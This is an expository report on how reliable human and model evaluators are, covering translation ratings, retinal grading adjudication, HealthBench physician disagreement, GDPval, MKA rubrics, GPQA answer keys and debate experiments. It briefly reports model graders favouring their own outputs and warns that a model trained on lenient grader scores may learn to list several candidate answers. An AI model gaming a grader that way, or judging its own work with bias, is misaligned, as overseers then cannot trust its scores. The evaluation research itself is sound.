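| From Chinese, first human | – | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| From Chinese, second human | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| From Chinese, best machine by error marks | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, whichever method they used. In the WMT ratings, the human translation had scored higher in only 12 of the 29 possible human-machine pairings. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check, and mark down free translations that a professional can see are correct.

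Some of the changes in ranking probably come from sparse data. WMT had less than one usable rating per segment, and its raters saw different documents for different systems. For translations from Chinese, raters also compared each entry with a human translation instead of the original. But the WMT ratings and the error marks differed most on human translations. For pairs of machine translations, the two measures gave the same order in 32 of 49 cases.

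Anyone who knows both languages can inspect the errors the professionals marked to see whether they simply favour the habits of their own trade. In German, the machine translations lost over four times as many points for mistranslation as the two ordinary human ones. Almost all the automatic scoring programs that Freitag and colleagues compared matched the professionals' ranking more closely than the WMT ratings did, so an inexpensive program can evidently come closer to careful judgement than quick human raters do.

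The professionals still differed in how harshly they rated. On translations from Chinese, the harshest of the six deducted 79 percent more points than the most lenient. This had little effect on the ranking because each professional rated all ten versions of the same documents, so a harsh rater lowered every version's score. A study that compares a model before and after fine-tuning can likewise have each evaluator rate both versions' answers to the same questions.

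The competition now relies on professionals. Kocmi (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, reports that the professionals used MQM for two language pairs and a shorter procedure, Error Span Annotation, for the rest. In Error Span Annotation, annotators mark each error as minor or major without naming its type, then score the translation out of 100. *In the Blind* (2026) analyses the ratings from the 2026 competition, which also used this procedure. The ratings contain 561,481 error marks on the output of 48 systems, but about four in five translated segments were annotated only once.

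Human translators no longer rank first in at least one language pair. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) asked professional translators to rate ten English–Japanese translations from the 2025 competition. The human version came between third and fifth, depending on how many translations the raters saw at once.

### Three specialists and a retinal photograph

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors grade the damage from photographs on a five-point scale: none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. One sign is the microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that is easy to miss. In earlier studies, graders agreed with a kappa of only 0.40 to 0.65.

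Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared single graders, majority votes and adjudication, which means settling a disagreement by discussion or by a further, more senior judge. Their adjudication had four steps:

1. Three retina specialists graded every image independently.
2. The team set aside every image on which at least one specialist differed from the others.
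3. The specialists reviewed those images together, partly by exchanging comments in their own time and partly in live sessions.
4. They continued until all three accepted one grade, which became the gold answer.

The final grade differed from the specialists' original majority grade on 113 (6 percent) of the 1,813 images clear enough to grade. It was more severe on 97 of these and less severe on 16. Most of the images showed healthy eyes, so the 6 percent figure understates how often the majority misgraded disease. On the 335 images that the final grades classed as diseased, the majority had been wrong 31 percent of the time. It had called 58 of the 125 mild cases healthy.

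Individually, the specialists had found 74 to 82 percent of the cases of moderate or worse disease, and their majority vote had found 88 percent. These figures are probably too high, since the same three people set the final grades. The procedure also could not catch a lesion that all three overlooked, because they discussed only the images they disagreed on.

Oversights help explain why most of the changed grades went up. Krause and colleagues also collected grades from three general ophthalmologists, and a retina specialist reviewed the 193 images on which the ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the adjudicated one. The most common reason for the difference, in 36 percent of cases, was a missed microaneurysm. A doctor who has spotted one can point it out to colleagues, who can then see it for themselves. But a panel that leaned towards caution would also have raised more grades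 than it lowered.

Krause and colleagues trained their model on about 1.6 million images with ordinary grades, so they did not test whether training on adjudicated labels makes a better model. They used 3,737 adjudicated images to choose settings such as the network design, and another 1,958 to test the result. For moderate or worse disease, the model's AUC (the chance that it scores a random image with the disease above a random one without it) was 0.986, compared with 0.942 for an earlier model. However, the new model also had more training images, higher resolution and a newer design. Without a matching model tuned on majority grades, we can't tell how much of the gain came from adjudication.

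Adjudication had a clearer effect on the test itself. For mild or worse disease, increasing the image resolution barely improved the AUC when the specialists' majority grades were the gold answers, but raised it from 0.952 to 0.984 when the adjudicated grades were used instead. At the lowest resolution, a microaneurysm might cover a single pixel or less. The sharper images probably helped the model find lesions that the majority had missed, and those finds counted as mistakes when the test used majority grades. The team has published its adjudicated grades for one public collection of images, so other developers can test against them.

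### Whether discussion finds the truth

The retina specialists always agreed in the end because their procedure required it. Some of that agreement may have been deference, as may some of the OpenAI researchers' 95 percent agreement on summaries they had discussed.

Conformity can even raise accuracy. Suppose three people vote on each of 100 cases, split two to one every time, and the majority is right in 70 cases. Before any discussion, 170 of the 300 individual votes are right, or 57 percent. If every dissenter then switches to the majority's answer without hearing any argument, 210 votes are right, or 70 percent. Individual accuracy has risen by 13 points, but a majority vote on the original answers would have given the same 70 correct answers.

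To do better than the vote, the group has to listen to the right dissenters. Let a be the share of their cases that dissenters win when they are right, and b the share they win when they are wrong. Discussion corrects 30a cases and spoils 70b, so it beats the vote only if

30a > 70b.

If dissenters who are right win half the time, those who are wrong must win less than about 21 percent of the time.

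Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, compared the results of discussion with known answers. They recruited 316 crowd workers for the main experiment, which had two tasks. In one, workers decided whether an Amazon review was sarcastic. In the other, they used a written definition to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. Known answers were available for 25 of those sentences.

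The design included several safeguards against conformity. Each worker first classified the texts alone, stated how confident they were and highlighted the words that supported their choice. This recorded disagreements before anyone knew what the others thought. The researchers then formed groups of three with one dissenter, although some shrank to two when a member dropped out. Members argued in writing under pseudonyms, and each had to comment in both of two rounds. Written reasons gave the others something to check besides the writer's confidence, and let the researchers see which arguments came up. After the discussion, everyone voted again in private and could choose "irresolvable" instead of either label. Workers with few disagreements had other texts to classify, so agreeing with everyone saved no effort.

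On the sentences with gold answers, workers who discussed their cases became more accurate. Two smaller groups did not improve detectably: 26 workers who saw how others had voted but could not discuss it, and 24 who simply reconsidered. This suggests that the workers who discussed cases were not just deferring to the majority, although a modest effect could go undetected in groups this small. The researchers measured the accuracy of individual votes, not group verdicts, so the result does not show that discussion was more accurate than a majority vote. They also left out votes that workers had changed to "irresolvable", which may have made the final votes look more accurate by removing doubtful cases.

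Schaekermann and colleagues also looked directly for conformity. In 136 discussions that began with two members against one, the group settled on the majority's original answer about half the time. But the other half includes both cases the dissenter won and cases that stayed unresolved, so dissenters may have won very few. The promised bonus also encouraged agreement, because a group would earn it only if every member voted for the correct answer.

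Some disagreements ended as soon as somebody pointed out an overlooked detail. Groups were less likely to settle a case when members attributed the disagreement to a vague definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste. When members thought a case needed more expertise, the groups that agreed were more likely to agree on the wrong answer, so discussion may be a poor substitute for specialist knowledge.

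The retina specialists had no "irresolvable" option. They found that the official definitions left some cases ambiguous between grades, and they agreed on finer definitions as they went. Some of their 113 changes may reflect a new convention rather than a missed lesion. A convention makes labels more consistent, but a different panel might have chosen a different one.

People can also defer to an earlier verdict without any conversation. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators documents with errors already marked and let them delete, change or add marks. In one document per language pair, the researchers planted false marks that labelled one or two random words as a major error. Reviewers left 13 percent of these false marks unchanged in translations from Chinese and 25 percent in translations into German. One reviewer left 79 percent unchanged.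 Researchers can measure undue deference directly from planted marks, but not from the final agreement rate.

### Separating time, context, expertise and discussion

The translation study gives fairly clean evidence on the effect of expertise, because crowd workers and professionals used the same 0–6 scale with the same context. Crowd workers gave the best human translation into German 5.31 on average and the best machine translation 5.11. Professionals gave them 5.16 and 3.95, so the gap grew from 0.20 to 1.21. For translations from Chinese, the gap grew from 0.05 to 0.31. Having professionals mark every error changed the ranking only by swapping two neighbouring systems in German and breaking one tie in the translations from Chinese. Professionals may have spent longer on each segment than the crowd workers did, which could explain some of the difference.

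Extra specialisation made less difference with the retinal images. Individual ophthalmologists found 75 to 76 percent of the cases of moderate or worse disease, and individual retina specialists found 74 to 82 percent, even though the specialists had helped set the gold answers.

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) treats context separately from the choice of raters, because some errors are visible only across sentences. For example, a name translated in two different ways can look fine in each sentence alone. Zouhar and colleagues varied another kind of context, the number of rival translations on the screen. When professionals saw three versions side by side instead of one, the average difference between two annotators' scores fell from 20 points to 17 on a scale of 100. The annotators also spent less time on each segment, 54 seconds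 instead of 78, partly because they could read the source once for several translations.

Discussion was the main addition in the experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues, but it also gave workers more time with each text.

Time is the hardest of the four to isolate. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that varied only how long people had to rate a model's answers, though it could have missed one. Several studies controlled or recorded the time without varying it. Raters in *HumT DumT* (2025) had to spend at least 20 seconds on each choice between two replies. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) examines how people read two replies before choosing one. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), the median time each of seven annotators took to compare a pair of short stories ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. Recorded times cannot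 show the effect of extra time, because a fast rater may be skilled and a slow one may be struggling or distracted.

The nearest substitute for a clean test of extra time is a second look by the same person. When the translators in Riley and colleagues' study reviewed their own earlier marks, without being told whose they were, they deleted about 10 percent and added 30 to 41 percent more. Their rankings then matched another professional's first pass 1 to 4 percentage points more often. But a second look also involves a fresh start and a prompt to search for missed errors. Likewise, professionals who spend an hour grading one answer bring expertise as well as time. A clean test would randomly assign similar raters to spend, say, two or twenty minutes on the same answers, with no discussion or outside sources, and compare both groups' verdicts with gold answers.

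## Panels of physicians and other professionals

Developers increasingly ask doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals to judge language models' work in their own fields. These professionals know the subject and sometimes spend an hour or more on a single comparison, so their verdicts should be closer than quick ratings to what careful evaluators would endorse on reflection. On many tasks, though, they agree with each other no more often than OpenAI's trained raters did about summaries of Reddit posts. Several projects have replaced the single overall verdict with a list of narrow criteria that an answer either meets or fails. Agreement then depends heavily on what the criteria cover.

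### HealthBench and its model grader

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, tests how well language models answer questions about health. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, most of them generated by language models. The median conversation has 11 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation of the test, gives an example from a conversation about chest pain, in which a reply earns nine points if it tells the user to call an ambulance on a Brazilian emergency number. A reply's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible.

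HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria, which apply to many conversations and are described by OpenAI as validated by physician consensus. That consensus was about what a good reply should do, so physicians could still disagree about whether a particular reply does it. For example, two physicians might agree that a reply should ask about missing symptoms but disagree about whether a given reply asks clearly enough.

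OpenAI used the consensus criteria to check its model grader, GPT-4.1, which reads a conversation, a reply and one criterion and decides whether the reply meets that criterion. Physicians made the same decision for 29,511 reply-criterion pairs. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' labels.

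F1 measures how well one set of labels recovers another. For the label "met", let a be the number of cases that both the grader and the physician marked as met, b the number that only the grader did, and c the number that only the physician did. Then

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c).

A value of 1 means a perfect match. The F1 for "not met" uses the same formula with the labels swapped, and macro F1 is the average of the two. Averaging matters because the physicians marked criteria as met in 77 percent of their judgements. A grader that marked everything as met would agree with them that often, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44, the average of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met". If GPT-4.1 marked criteria as met about as often as the physicians did, its macro F1 of 0.709 corresponds to agreement on about 79 percent of cases.

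HealthBench reports that physicians agreed with each other 55 to 75 percent of the time, and that GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as often. That range is hard to reconcile with the labels. At least one physician dissented on 22.5 percent of cases, so pairs of physicians must have agreed at least 77.5 percent of the time on average. Even within the seven groups of cases that Borgohain and Mariathas compared, agreement was roughly 70 to 81 percent. The macro F1 between physicians ran from 0.57 to 0.73 across themes, so "55 to 75 percent" may describe F1 scores and not shares of matching labels. By either measure, GPT-4.1 performed about as well as a physician. The physicians' agreement was modest after correction for chance. With 77 percent of labels positive, chance alone would produce 65 percent agreement, so kappa is about 0.37.

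### Where the physicians disagreed

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, coding each "met" as 1 and each "not met" as 0. They estimated how much of the variance came from some physicians being more lenient than others and how much from some criteria being easier to meet. Physician identity explained 2.4 percent and the criterion explained 15.8 percent, leaving 81.8 percent unexplained by either.

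The rate at which physicians marked criteria as met varied less between physicians (a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points) than between criteria (about 17 points). Differences in leniency therefore had little effect on disagreement. If every physician had been equally lenient, the share of cases with a dissenter would have fallen only from 22.5 to about 21.6 percent. Borgohain and Mariathas also removed the votes of seven physicians whose labels were unusual, which lowered that share by 0.06 points.

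Specialty made little difference either. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed reliably in how often their cases caused disagreement, and physicians judging within their own specialty agreed no more than others. (The data did not record each physician's specialty, so the researchers inferred it from the cases each one received, and they acknowledge that this could have hidden a real effect.)

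Missing information mattered more. Physicians had already tagged some of the conversations, in a separate group decision, by the kind of uncertainty involved. In some, the user had left out relevant facts or phrased the question ambiguously, which a follow-up question could fix. In others, the facts were there but medicine had no settled answer.

| Kind of conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
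|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Missing or ambiguous information | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

The chance that physicians disagreed was 28% when information was missing and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. The odds of disagreement, which are the chance of disagreeing divided by the chance of agreeing, were about 2.55 times as high when information was missing (0.39 versus 0.15). Genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Physicians can agree that a reply admits the evidence is mixed, even if they would not agree on the treatment.

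These figures suggest improving the questions before replacing the raters. Physicians disagreed on 19.2 percent of cases across the three kinds of conversation. If conversations with missing information had caused no more disagreement than clear ones, the rate would have been 13.3 percent, nearly a third lower. Borgohain and Mariathas stress that the tags explain only about 3 percent of the variance in disagreement, but this is compatible with a drop of that size. The tags are poor at predicting which cases will split physicians, because physicians agreed on 72 percent of the cases with missing information.

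The estimate assumes that the missing information caused the disagreement, but the odds ratio compares raw rates without adjusting for which criteria the physicians were applying. Cases about seeking context had the highest disagreement rate of any group, at 30 percent, and such criteria may be both harder to judge and more common when a user has left something out. Filling in the gaps would also change what the test measures, since real users leave out symptoms and medicines. A developer who wants to keep vague questions could instead tell raters how a good reply handles them, for example whether it should ask for the missing details first or give advice for each possibility.

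### What the leftover variance contains

Borgohain and Mariathas treat the 81.8 percent as two kinds of noise, using terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors. Pattern noise is a physician's consistent but personal reaction to a particular case, and occasion noise is variation that would disappear or reverse if the same physician judged the case on another day. But their model has no term for the case itself, so the leftover variance also includes real differences between replies. For example, if one reply tells the user to call an ambulance and another does not, their labels may differ even though every physician labels both correctly.

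The rate of disagreement gives a rough way to separate these. Two labels on the same case differ 22.5 percent of the time. For labels of 0 and 1, the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.1125. Subtracting the 0.0043 that comes from leniency leaves 0.108, which is 60 percent of the total variance of 0.181.

| Source of variance in the labels | Share |
|---|---|
| Leniency of the physician | 2.4% |
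| Ease of the criterion | 15.8% |
| Differences between replies that physicians agree about | about 22% |
| Unexplained disagreement about the same reply | about 60% |

About a quarter of the leftover variance is therefore not disagreement. We also can't assume that the rest is pure noise, because 94 percent of cases had exactly two graders. When two physicians split, no majority shows which of them is more likely to have slipped, or whether either did. If every physician had a 13 percent chance of a slip on every case, about 22.5 percent of cases would split. The same number would split if physicians never slipped but held firm and evenly divided opinions on 45 percent of cases. As with the summaries, more labels per case would help distinguish slips from real disagreement.

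No physician judged the same case twice, so the data cannot show how much of the disagreement would remain if physicians reconsidered their judgments. The disagreement was also nearly impossible to predict. A model given features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion had an AUC of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, and models given a numerical summary of the full text did no better than chance.

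### Comparing model graders with physicians

Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and 1,022 criteria for Japan. For each case, two physicians who had not prepared it judged one model's reply. They agreed on 75.6 percent of the 911 judgements that both made on the same text, with a kappa of 0.51 and a macro F1 of 0.756. Raw agreement was slightly lower than in the original HealthBench data, but kappa was clearly higher because "met" and "not met" were about equally common, which put chance agreement at only about 50 percent.

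A review group that included physicians then adjudicated the disagreements, and Hisada and colleagues compared nine configurations of model graders with the resulting gold answers. All nine scored above the physicians' 0.756, with macro F1 scores from 0.795 to 0.851. This doesn't show that the models outperformed the physicians, because the models were scored against adjudicated labels, from which many individual mistakes had been removed, while each physician was scored against another physician's unadjudicated labels.

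How often the physicians matched the gold answers can be estimated from how often they agreed with each other. Assuming the review group did not change labels the two physicians agreed on, both matched the gold answer on 75.6 percent of the shared items. Exactly one matched it on the other 24.4 percent, because there were only two possible labels. The average physician therefore matched the gold answers on 75.6 + 24.4/2 = 87.8 percent of items, compared with about 85 percent for the best model grader. The physicians' figure is inflated because their own labels helped set the gold answers, so the best graders seem to have been roughly as good as one physician.

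In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had physicians label short answers to medical exam questions as correct or incorrect, with an option to abstain. They compared each physician with the consensus of the others, so that no one was scored against their own vote. Agreement (kappa) was 0.709 for the physicians and 0.694 for the best of nine model graders. Physicians also abstained more often as questions got harder, which matters for careful judgement, while seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51 percent of answers.

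Zheng and colleagues had enough labels to look for systematic differences. Their test, ClinConsensus, has 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 criteria each. Two groups, of 90 and 45 physicians, judged replies from 11 models to 250 of the cases, and each group made 82,500 decisions. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro F1, averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which model wrote the replies. Low agreement came mostly from replies that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to go to hospital or who should not take a drug.

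The study's main grader, GPT-5.1, had a macro F1 of 0.779 against one group and 0.738 against the other, close to the physicians' own figure. But it marked only 37 percent of criteria as met, while the two groups marked 51 and 54 percent. A grader can evidently have a respectable macro F1 and still differ greatly in strictness from the people it is compared with. As with the harsh translators, this strictness need not distort a comparison between two versions of a model, unless the grader is stricter with one version's style.

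Zheng and colleagues also trained a small model on physicians' labels. It scored 0.844 and 0.808 against the two groups, higher than the groups scored against each other. This is possible because the agreement ceiling is usually higher than the agreement between individual raters, but the model may also have learned errors the physicians share.

### Professionals who spend an hour on each comparison

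HealthBench's physicians judged one criterion at a time. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) collected overall verdicts on whole pieces of work. OpenAI built the test from tasks in 44 occupations. The tasks, such as preparing a legal memo, a spreadsheet or a slide deck, take an experienced professional seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other professionals in the same occupation received the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, at least one by a person and at least one by a model. They ranked the work and explained their choices in writing, taking more than an hour per comparison on average.

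This comes closer to considered judgement than almost any other rating described so far, but the professionals agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with them 66 percent of the time.

The agreement formula makes these figures hard to compare with others. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the rater preferred the model's work, 0 if the rater preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two raters with scores H₁ and H₂, agreement is

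1 − |H₁ − H₂|,

averaged over pairs of raters, then over pieces of work. Two raters who pick the same winner score 1, two who pick opposite winners score 0, and a rater who picks a winner while the other calls a tie earns half credit.

Suppose two professionals judge ten comparisons. They pick the same winner in six and opposite winners in two, and in the other two only one of them calls a tie. Their verdicts match 60 percent of the time, but GDPval's formula gives 70 percent. Stiennon and colleagues, who studied the summaries, excluded comparisons on which either person was indifferent, which would give six out of eight, or 75 percent. GDPval's 71 percent may therefore represent less agreement than the 73 percent they found between researchers.

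The agreement expected by chance is also uncertain. Two people choosing at random among the three verdicts would score 56 percent. If a weak model's work lost 85 percent of its comparisons and nobody called a tie, raters would agree on about 75 percent of them by chance. Patwardhan and colleagues found higher agreement on less capable models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. They did not report kappa because their verdicts are ordered, although versions of kappa exist for ordered verdicts.

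The experts evidently still disagreed after an hour of attention, and it's unclear how much of that disagreement was error. They weighed structure, style, format, appearance and relevance as well as correctness. Among the models tested, GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy and Claude Opus 4.1 on formatting and layout. Two financial analysts could examine the same files properly and still reach different verdicts if one cares most about the figures and the other about a presentable report. If so, both might keep their verdicts however long they reflected, and the right measurement would be how evaluators' verdicts are split.

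Raters could also sometimes tell which model had produced a response, even though this was concealed, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Raters who recognised a model and had an opinion about it would have agreed for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. The automated grader matched professionals less closely on work by capable OpenAI models, which is consistent with a tendency to favour output like its own. Philipp and colleagues found that four of the five models they tested for this rated their own answers more favourably than unrelated models did.

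### Criteria that state the expected answer

Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, report almost perfect agreement on similar work. MKA is a Google DeepMind test of 200 professional tasks that involve reading drawings, charts, maps and other images. One example, from a separate public set of ten similar tasks, requires the model to trace staff movements between 15 departments across two charts and produce a workbook that ranks where each department's staff come from. For each task, a professional spent three to eight hours gathering the files, solving the problem and writing criteria, and a second professional in the same line of work reviewed the result. Tasks have an average of 71 criteria, each stating directly what the rater should find, such as a value and how far the answer may deviate from it.

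Three experts independently judged one model's work on each of 50 tasks. Weighted by importance, they agreed on 99.8 percent of judgements, compared with 58 percent expected by chance. Singh and colleagues used GDPval's formula, but because the experts could choose only "pass" or "fail", it gives an ordinary agreement rate. Half credit for ties therefore can't explain the gap between 71 and 99.8 percent.

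Singh and colleagues expected such agreement because their criteria check facts and explicit formatting rules. They also selected which criteria to test, keeping those with the three highest importance weights and dropping some redundant checks that the work had passed. Even so, the result implies that each expert made only about one error per thousand judgements, which is very few for people checking charts and spreadsheets by hand. The result needs replication before it is treated as typical.

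The automated grader agreed with the experts on 96.2 percent of judgements. It passed 7.1 percent of the criteria that most experts marked as failed (its false positive rate) and failed 2.1 percent of those that most experts marked as passed. It often gave too much credit when a file contained the right value somewhere but presented a different one as the answer. Small errors of this kind can matter if a developer trains a model on the grader's scores, because the model may learn to include several candidate answers.

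HealthBench's criteria are narrow too, but its physicians agreed much less often, probably because a narrow criterion can still require a value judgement. Borgohain and Mariathas used three language models to sort the criteria by type and classed about 70 percent as normative, meaning that the evaluator must judge whether something is good or appropriate rather than whether it is present. Physicians disagreed more on criteria with more normative wording, but this explained only about 1 percent of the variation. The comparison covered only 34 criteria, most of them normative, so it was unlikely to detect a larger effect.

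Raters can also disagree when they are shown the correct answer. Philipp and colleagues' physicians judged each short reply against a reference answer, yet their average pairwise kappa was only 0.612. They had to decide whether differently worded replies were complete enough and free of false statements, and the reference answer alone was not enough to determine that. MKA's criteria leave little of that decision to the rater.

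### Whether narrow criteria capture the whole judgement

There is a good argument that narrow criteria measure considered judgement better. The person who writes them can spend hours on the problem, consult sources and decide what matters before seeing any model's answer, so a fluent or flattering reply is less likely to sway the verdict. Raters then only have to check the answer against the criteria. On this view, the near-perfect agreement in MKA means that the final score closely reflects one careful judgement.

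But high agreement shows only that raters apply the list in the same way, and the list itself may be wrong. Hisada and colleagues found examples when they compared a plain Japanese translation of HealthBench with their adapted version. In the chest pain conversation, the translated criterion still required a Brazilian emergency number, so none of 54 replies met it. After the physicians changed the number to Japan's 119, 48 of the same 54 replies did. Careful raters would have agreed that the replies did not contain the Brazilian number, but their verdicts would not have shown whether the replies were useful to a patient in Japan.

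More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control had nothing to do with Japan. One criterion deducted 8 points for correct first aid. In another conversation, one criterion gave 7 points for advising the user to stop a medicine, and another deducted 10 for the same advice. Such mistakes can survive because a rater who judges criteria one at a time need not consider whether the whole list makes sense.

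A list of criteria may also include more than good professionals would require. Zheng and colleagues had physicians from leading Chinese hospitals write their own answers to 285 ClinConsensus cases, which other physicians then judged against the criteria. On average, the answers met 10.2 out of 30 criteria, or 34 percent. This score doesn't show whether the physicians left out a great deal that mattered or the lists include much that a competent doctor would reasonably omit. Long answers also score higher if they touch on more items, yet a patient might well endorse a short answer that covers 10 criteria over a long one that covers 15.

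Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, tested more directly whether a list reflects its author's overall judgement. They studied a system that turns recorded medical consultations into notes for the patient's record. For each of 823 cases, two clinicians worked separately in the following way:

1. The clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, then compared three to five versions of the note and picked the best and the worst.
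2. The clinician wrote a list of weighted criteria for judging notes on that case.
3. A language model scored both notes against the list three times.
4. The researchers accepted the list only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score.

This test is lenient in one respect, because the best and worst notes should be the easiest to tell apart. Yet only 3,060 of the 5,797 lists that clinicians created, or 53 percent, passed. Some of the failed lists may have been early drafts, and the scoring model may have misapplied others that were sound. But clinicians evidently could not rely on a list of criteria to reproduce a choice they had just made.

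Lists that passed still differed between clinicians. Shah and colleagues used each accepted list to rank ten notes per case and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the later rounds of the study, tau between two clinicians' lists was 0.38 to 0.43. Ignoring ties, two lists put a given pair of notes in the same order about 70 percent of the time. They disagreed because the clinicians had asked for different things or weighted them differently. Inconsistent scoring was not the cause, since repeated scoring of a note against one list usually gave identical results. Tau may also have been low partly because the notes were good by then, with a median score of about 95 percent, and so were hard to rank.

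Criteria can thus move disagreement from rating answers to writing the list. Once there is a single list, a developer sees raters agree nearly every time, and the choices that professionals would have argued about are hidden in its contents and weights. Adding more criteria helps with omissions but not with trade-offs. Suppose a report meets 69 of 70 criteria and fails only the one for the dose of a drug. No careful physician would endorse it, but on a scale with weights from 1 to 5, as in MKA, it would still score at least 93 percent, because the dose could account for at most 5 of 74 points.

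Narrow criteria are probably the better measure for questions with a checkable answer, since an expert's general impression adds little when the question is whether a total is correct. For other questions, the criteria cover only the part of a considered judgement that someone wrote down in advance. Researchers could estimate how much is missing by collecting both criteria-based scores and overall verdicts on the same work. GDPval would be a convenient place to start because its public tasks now come with expert-written criteria, which Singh and colleagues used to grade a model, and professionals have already compared whole pieces of work on those tasks. If the scores and overall verdicts differed most among the strongest models, that would be a reason not to rely on criteria to track further improvement.

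## Exam questions with withheld answers

When researchers know the correct answer to a question and the evaluator doesn't, they can measure how often the evaluator is right, which an agreement rate can't show. This only works if the answer key is correct, and the people who write answer keys can make mistakes. Reviewers who rechecked several well-known exams for language models found errors in a large share of the questions.

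### Building the gold answers for GPQA

GPQA is a set of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) designed it to be "Google-proof", so that a clever outsider with a search engine would still usually fail. Each question went through five steps:

1. A specialist wrote the question, marked the correct option and explained it.
2. A second specialist in the same field answered it, then commented on the question and the writer's answer.
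3. The writer revised the question.
4. Another specialist answered the revised version.
5. Three skilled people from outside the field tried it, with free use of the web.

The team roughly estimated that writing a question took half an hour and each specialist check took a quarter of an hour. The non-specialists, who could earn large bonuses for correct answers, spent more than half an hour on each question. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that specialists who had or were studying for a PhD in the field chose the writer's answer 65 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for non-specialists and 25 percent expected from guessing.

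The non-specialists spent about twice as long as the specialists and scored only 9 percentage points above chance. Extra time and a search engine evidently do not replace specialist training on questions like these. But the question writers were trying to stump non-specialists, so this score is weak evidence of how non-specialists would do on ordinary scientific questions.

The procedure allowed only one revision, so any fault the second specialist noticed stayed in the question. The first specialist to check one question on quantum computing liked it a lot, but the second pointed out that its wording confused a quantum state with an operation on states. One of its formulas was also wrong, though a physicist who contacted the team could still tell from the mathematics that the gold answer was correct. Specialists can therefore choose the gold answer even when the question is faulty.

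### When specialists withdrew their answers

The GPQA team read what the specialists had written about the questions on which they differed from the writer. In about a quarter of these cases, the specialist had admitted or described a mistake of their own. Counting those as agreement raises the specialists' accuracy to 65 + 0.25 × 35, or about 74 percent. (*Sanity Checks* describes the discounted cases as flawed questions, but the flaws were in the specialists' answers.)

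This correction is a judgement on reflection, because the specialist gave an answer, learned what the writer thought, looked again and changed their mind. It is good evidence for the gold answer, since the specialist knew enough to object and had already committed to a different answer.

The correction could also make the gold answers look better than they are. The specialists reconsidered with the official answer in front of them, and some may have deferred to it, as some professional translators did when they left planted false error marks in place. The correction can also only raise the figure, because the team looked for changes of mind only among specialists who had disagreed with the writer.

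Some of that agreement was probably luck. Suppose specialists knew the answer to a share k of the questions and guessed among the four options on the rest. Then

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.65,

so k is 0.53, and about 12 of every 65 matches are lucky guesses. If they could always narrow the choice to two options before guessing, the number rises to 35. A lucky match does not count against a gold answer, but it gives little support either. On the other hand, the remaining 26 percent of disagreements are not all bad questions, since specialists can make mistakes they never recognise. The true share of sound questions could be above or below 74 percent.

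Developers mostly use a subset called GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. It includes only questions that most non-specialists got wrong and that either both specialists got right, or one got right while the other admitted a clear mistake. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applied a statistical test to 165 of the Diamond questions and flagged six. On each of these, weaker models answered almost at random while stronger ones chose the same option, which the answer key marks as wrong. Either the key is wrong or the stronger models were all misled by an option designed to mislead, and it would take a specialist to tell which.

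Researchers can avoid part of this problem by creating the errors themselves. *DeepFact* (2026) altered sentences from AI-written research reports to make them false, then hid them among the claims that PhD-level specialists were checking. A quarter of all the items were tests, with four false claims for every true one. The researchers knew the altered sentences were false, so they needed little expertise to build the test. However, they later revealed the test items and asked the specialists to confirm them, so the specialists were again judging with the answer in view.

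### Judges with and without debate

Researchers can use gold answers to test whether an aid, such as a debate between two experts, leads people to better verdicts. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) took its questions from QuALITY, a reading test on long texts whose gold answers had the unanimous support of readers with unlimited time. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers. The judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations from the story that they chose to reveal.

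The comparison condition was consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues regard it as a worst case of RLHF, because the judge hears from one articulate source and cannot check what it leaves out.

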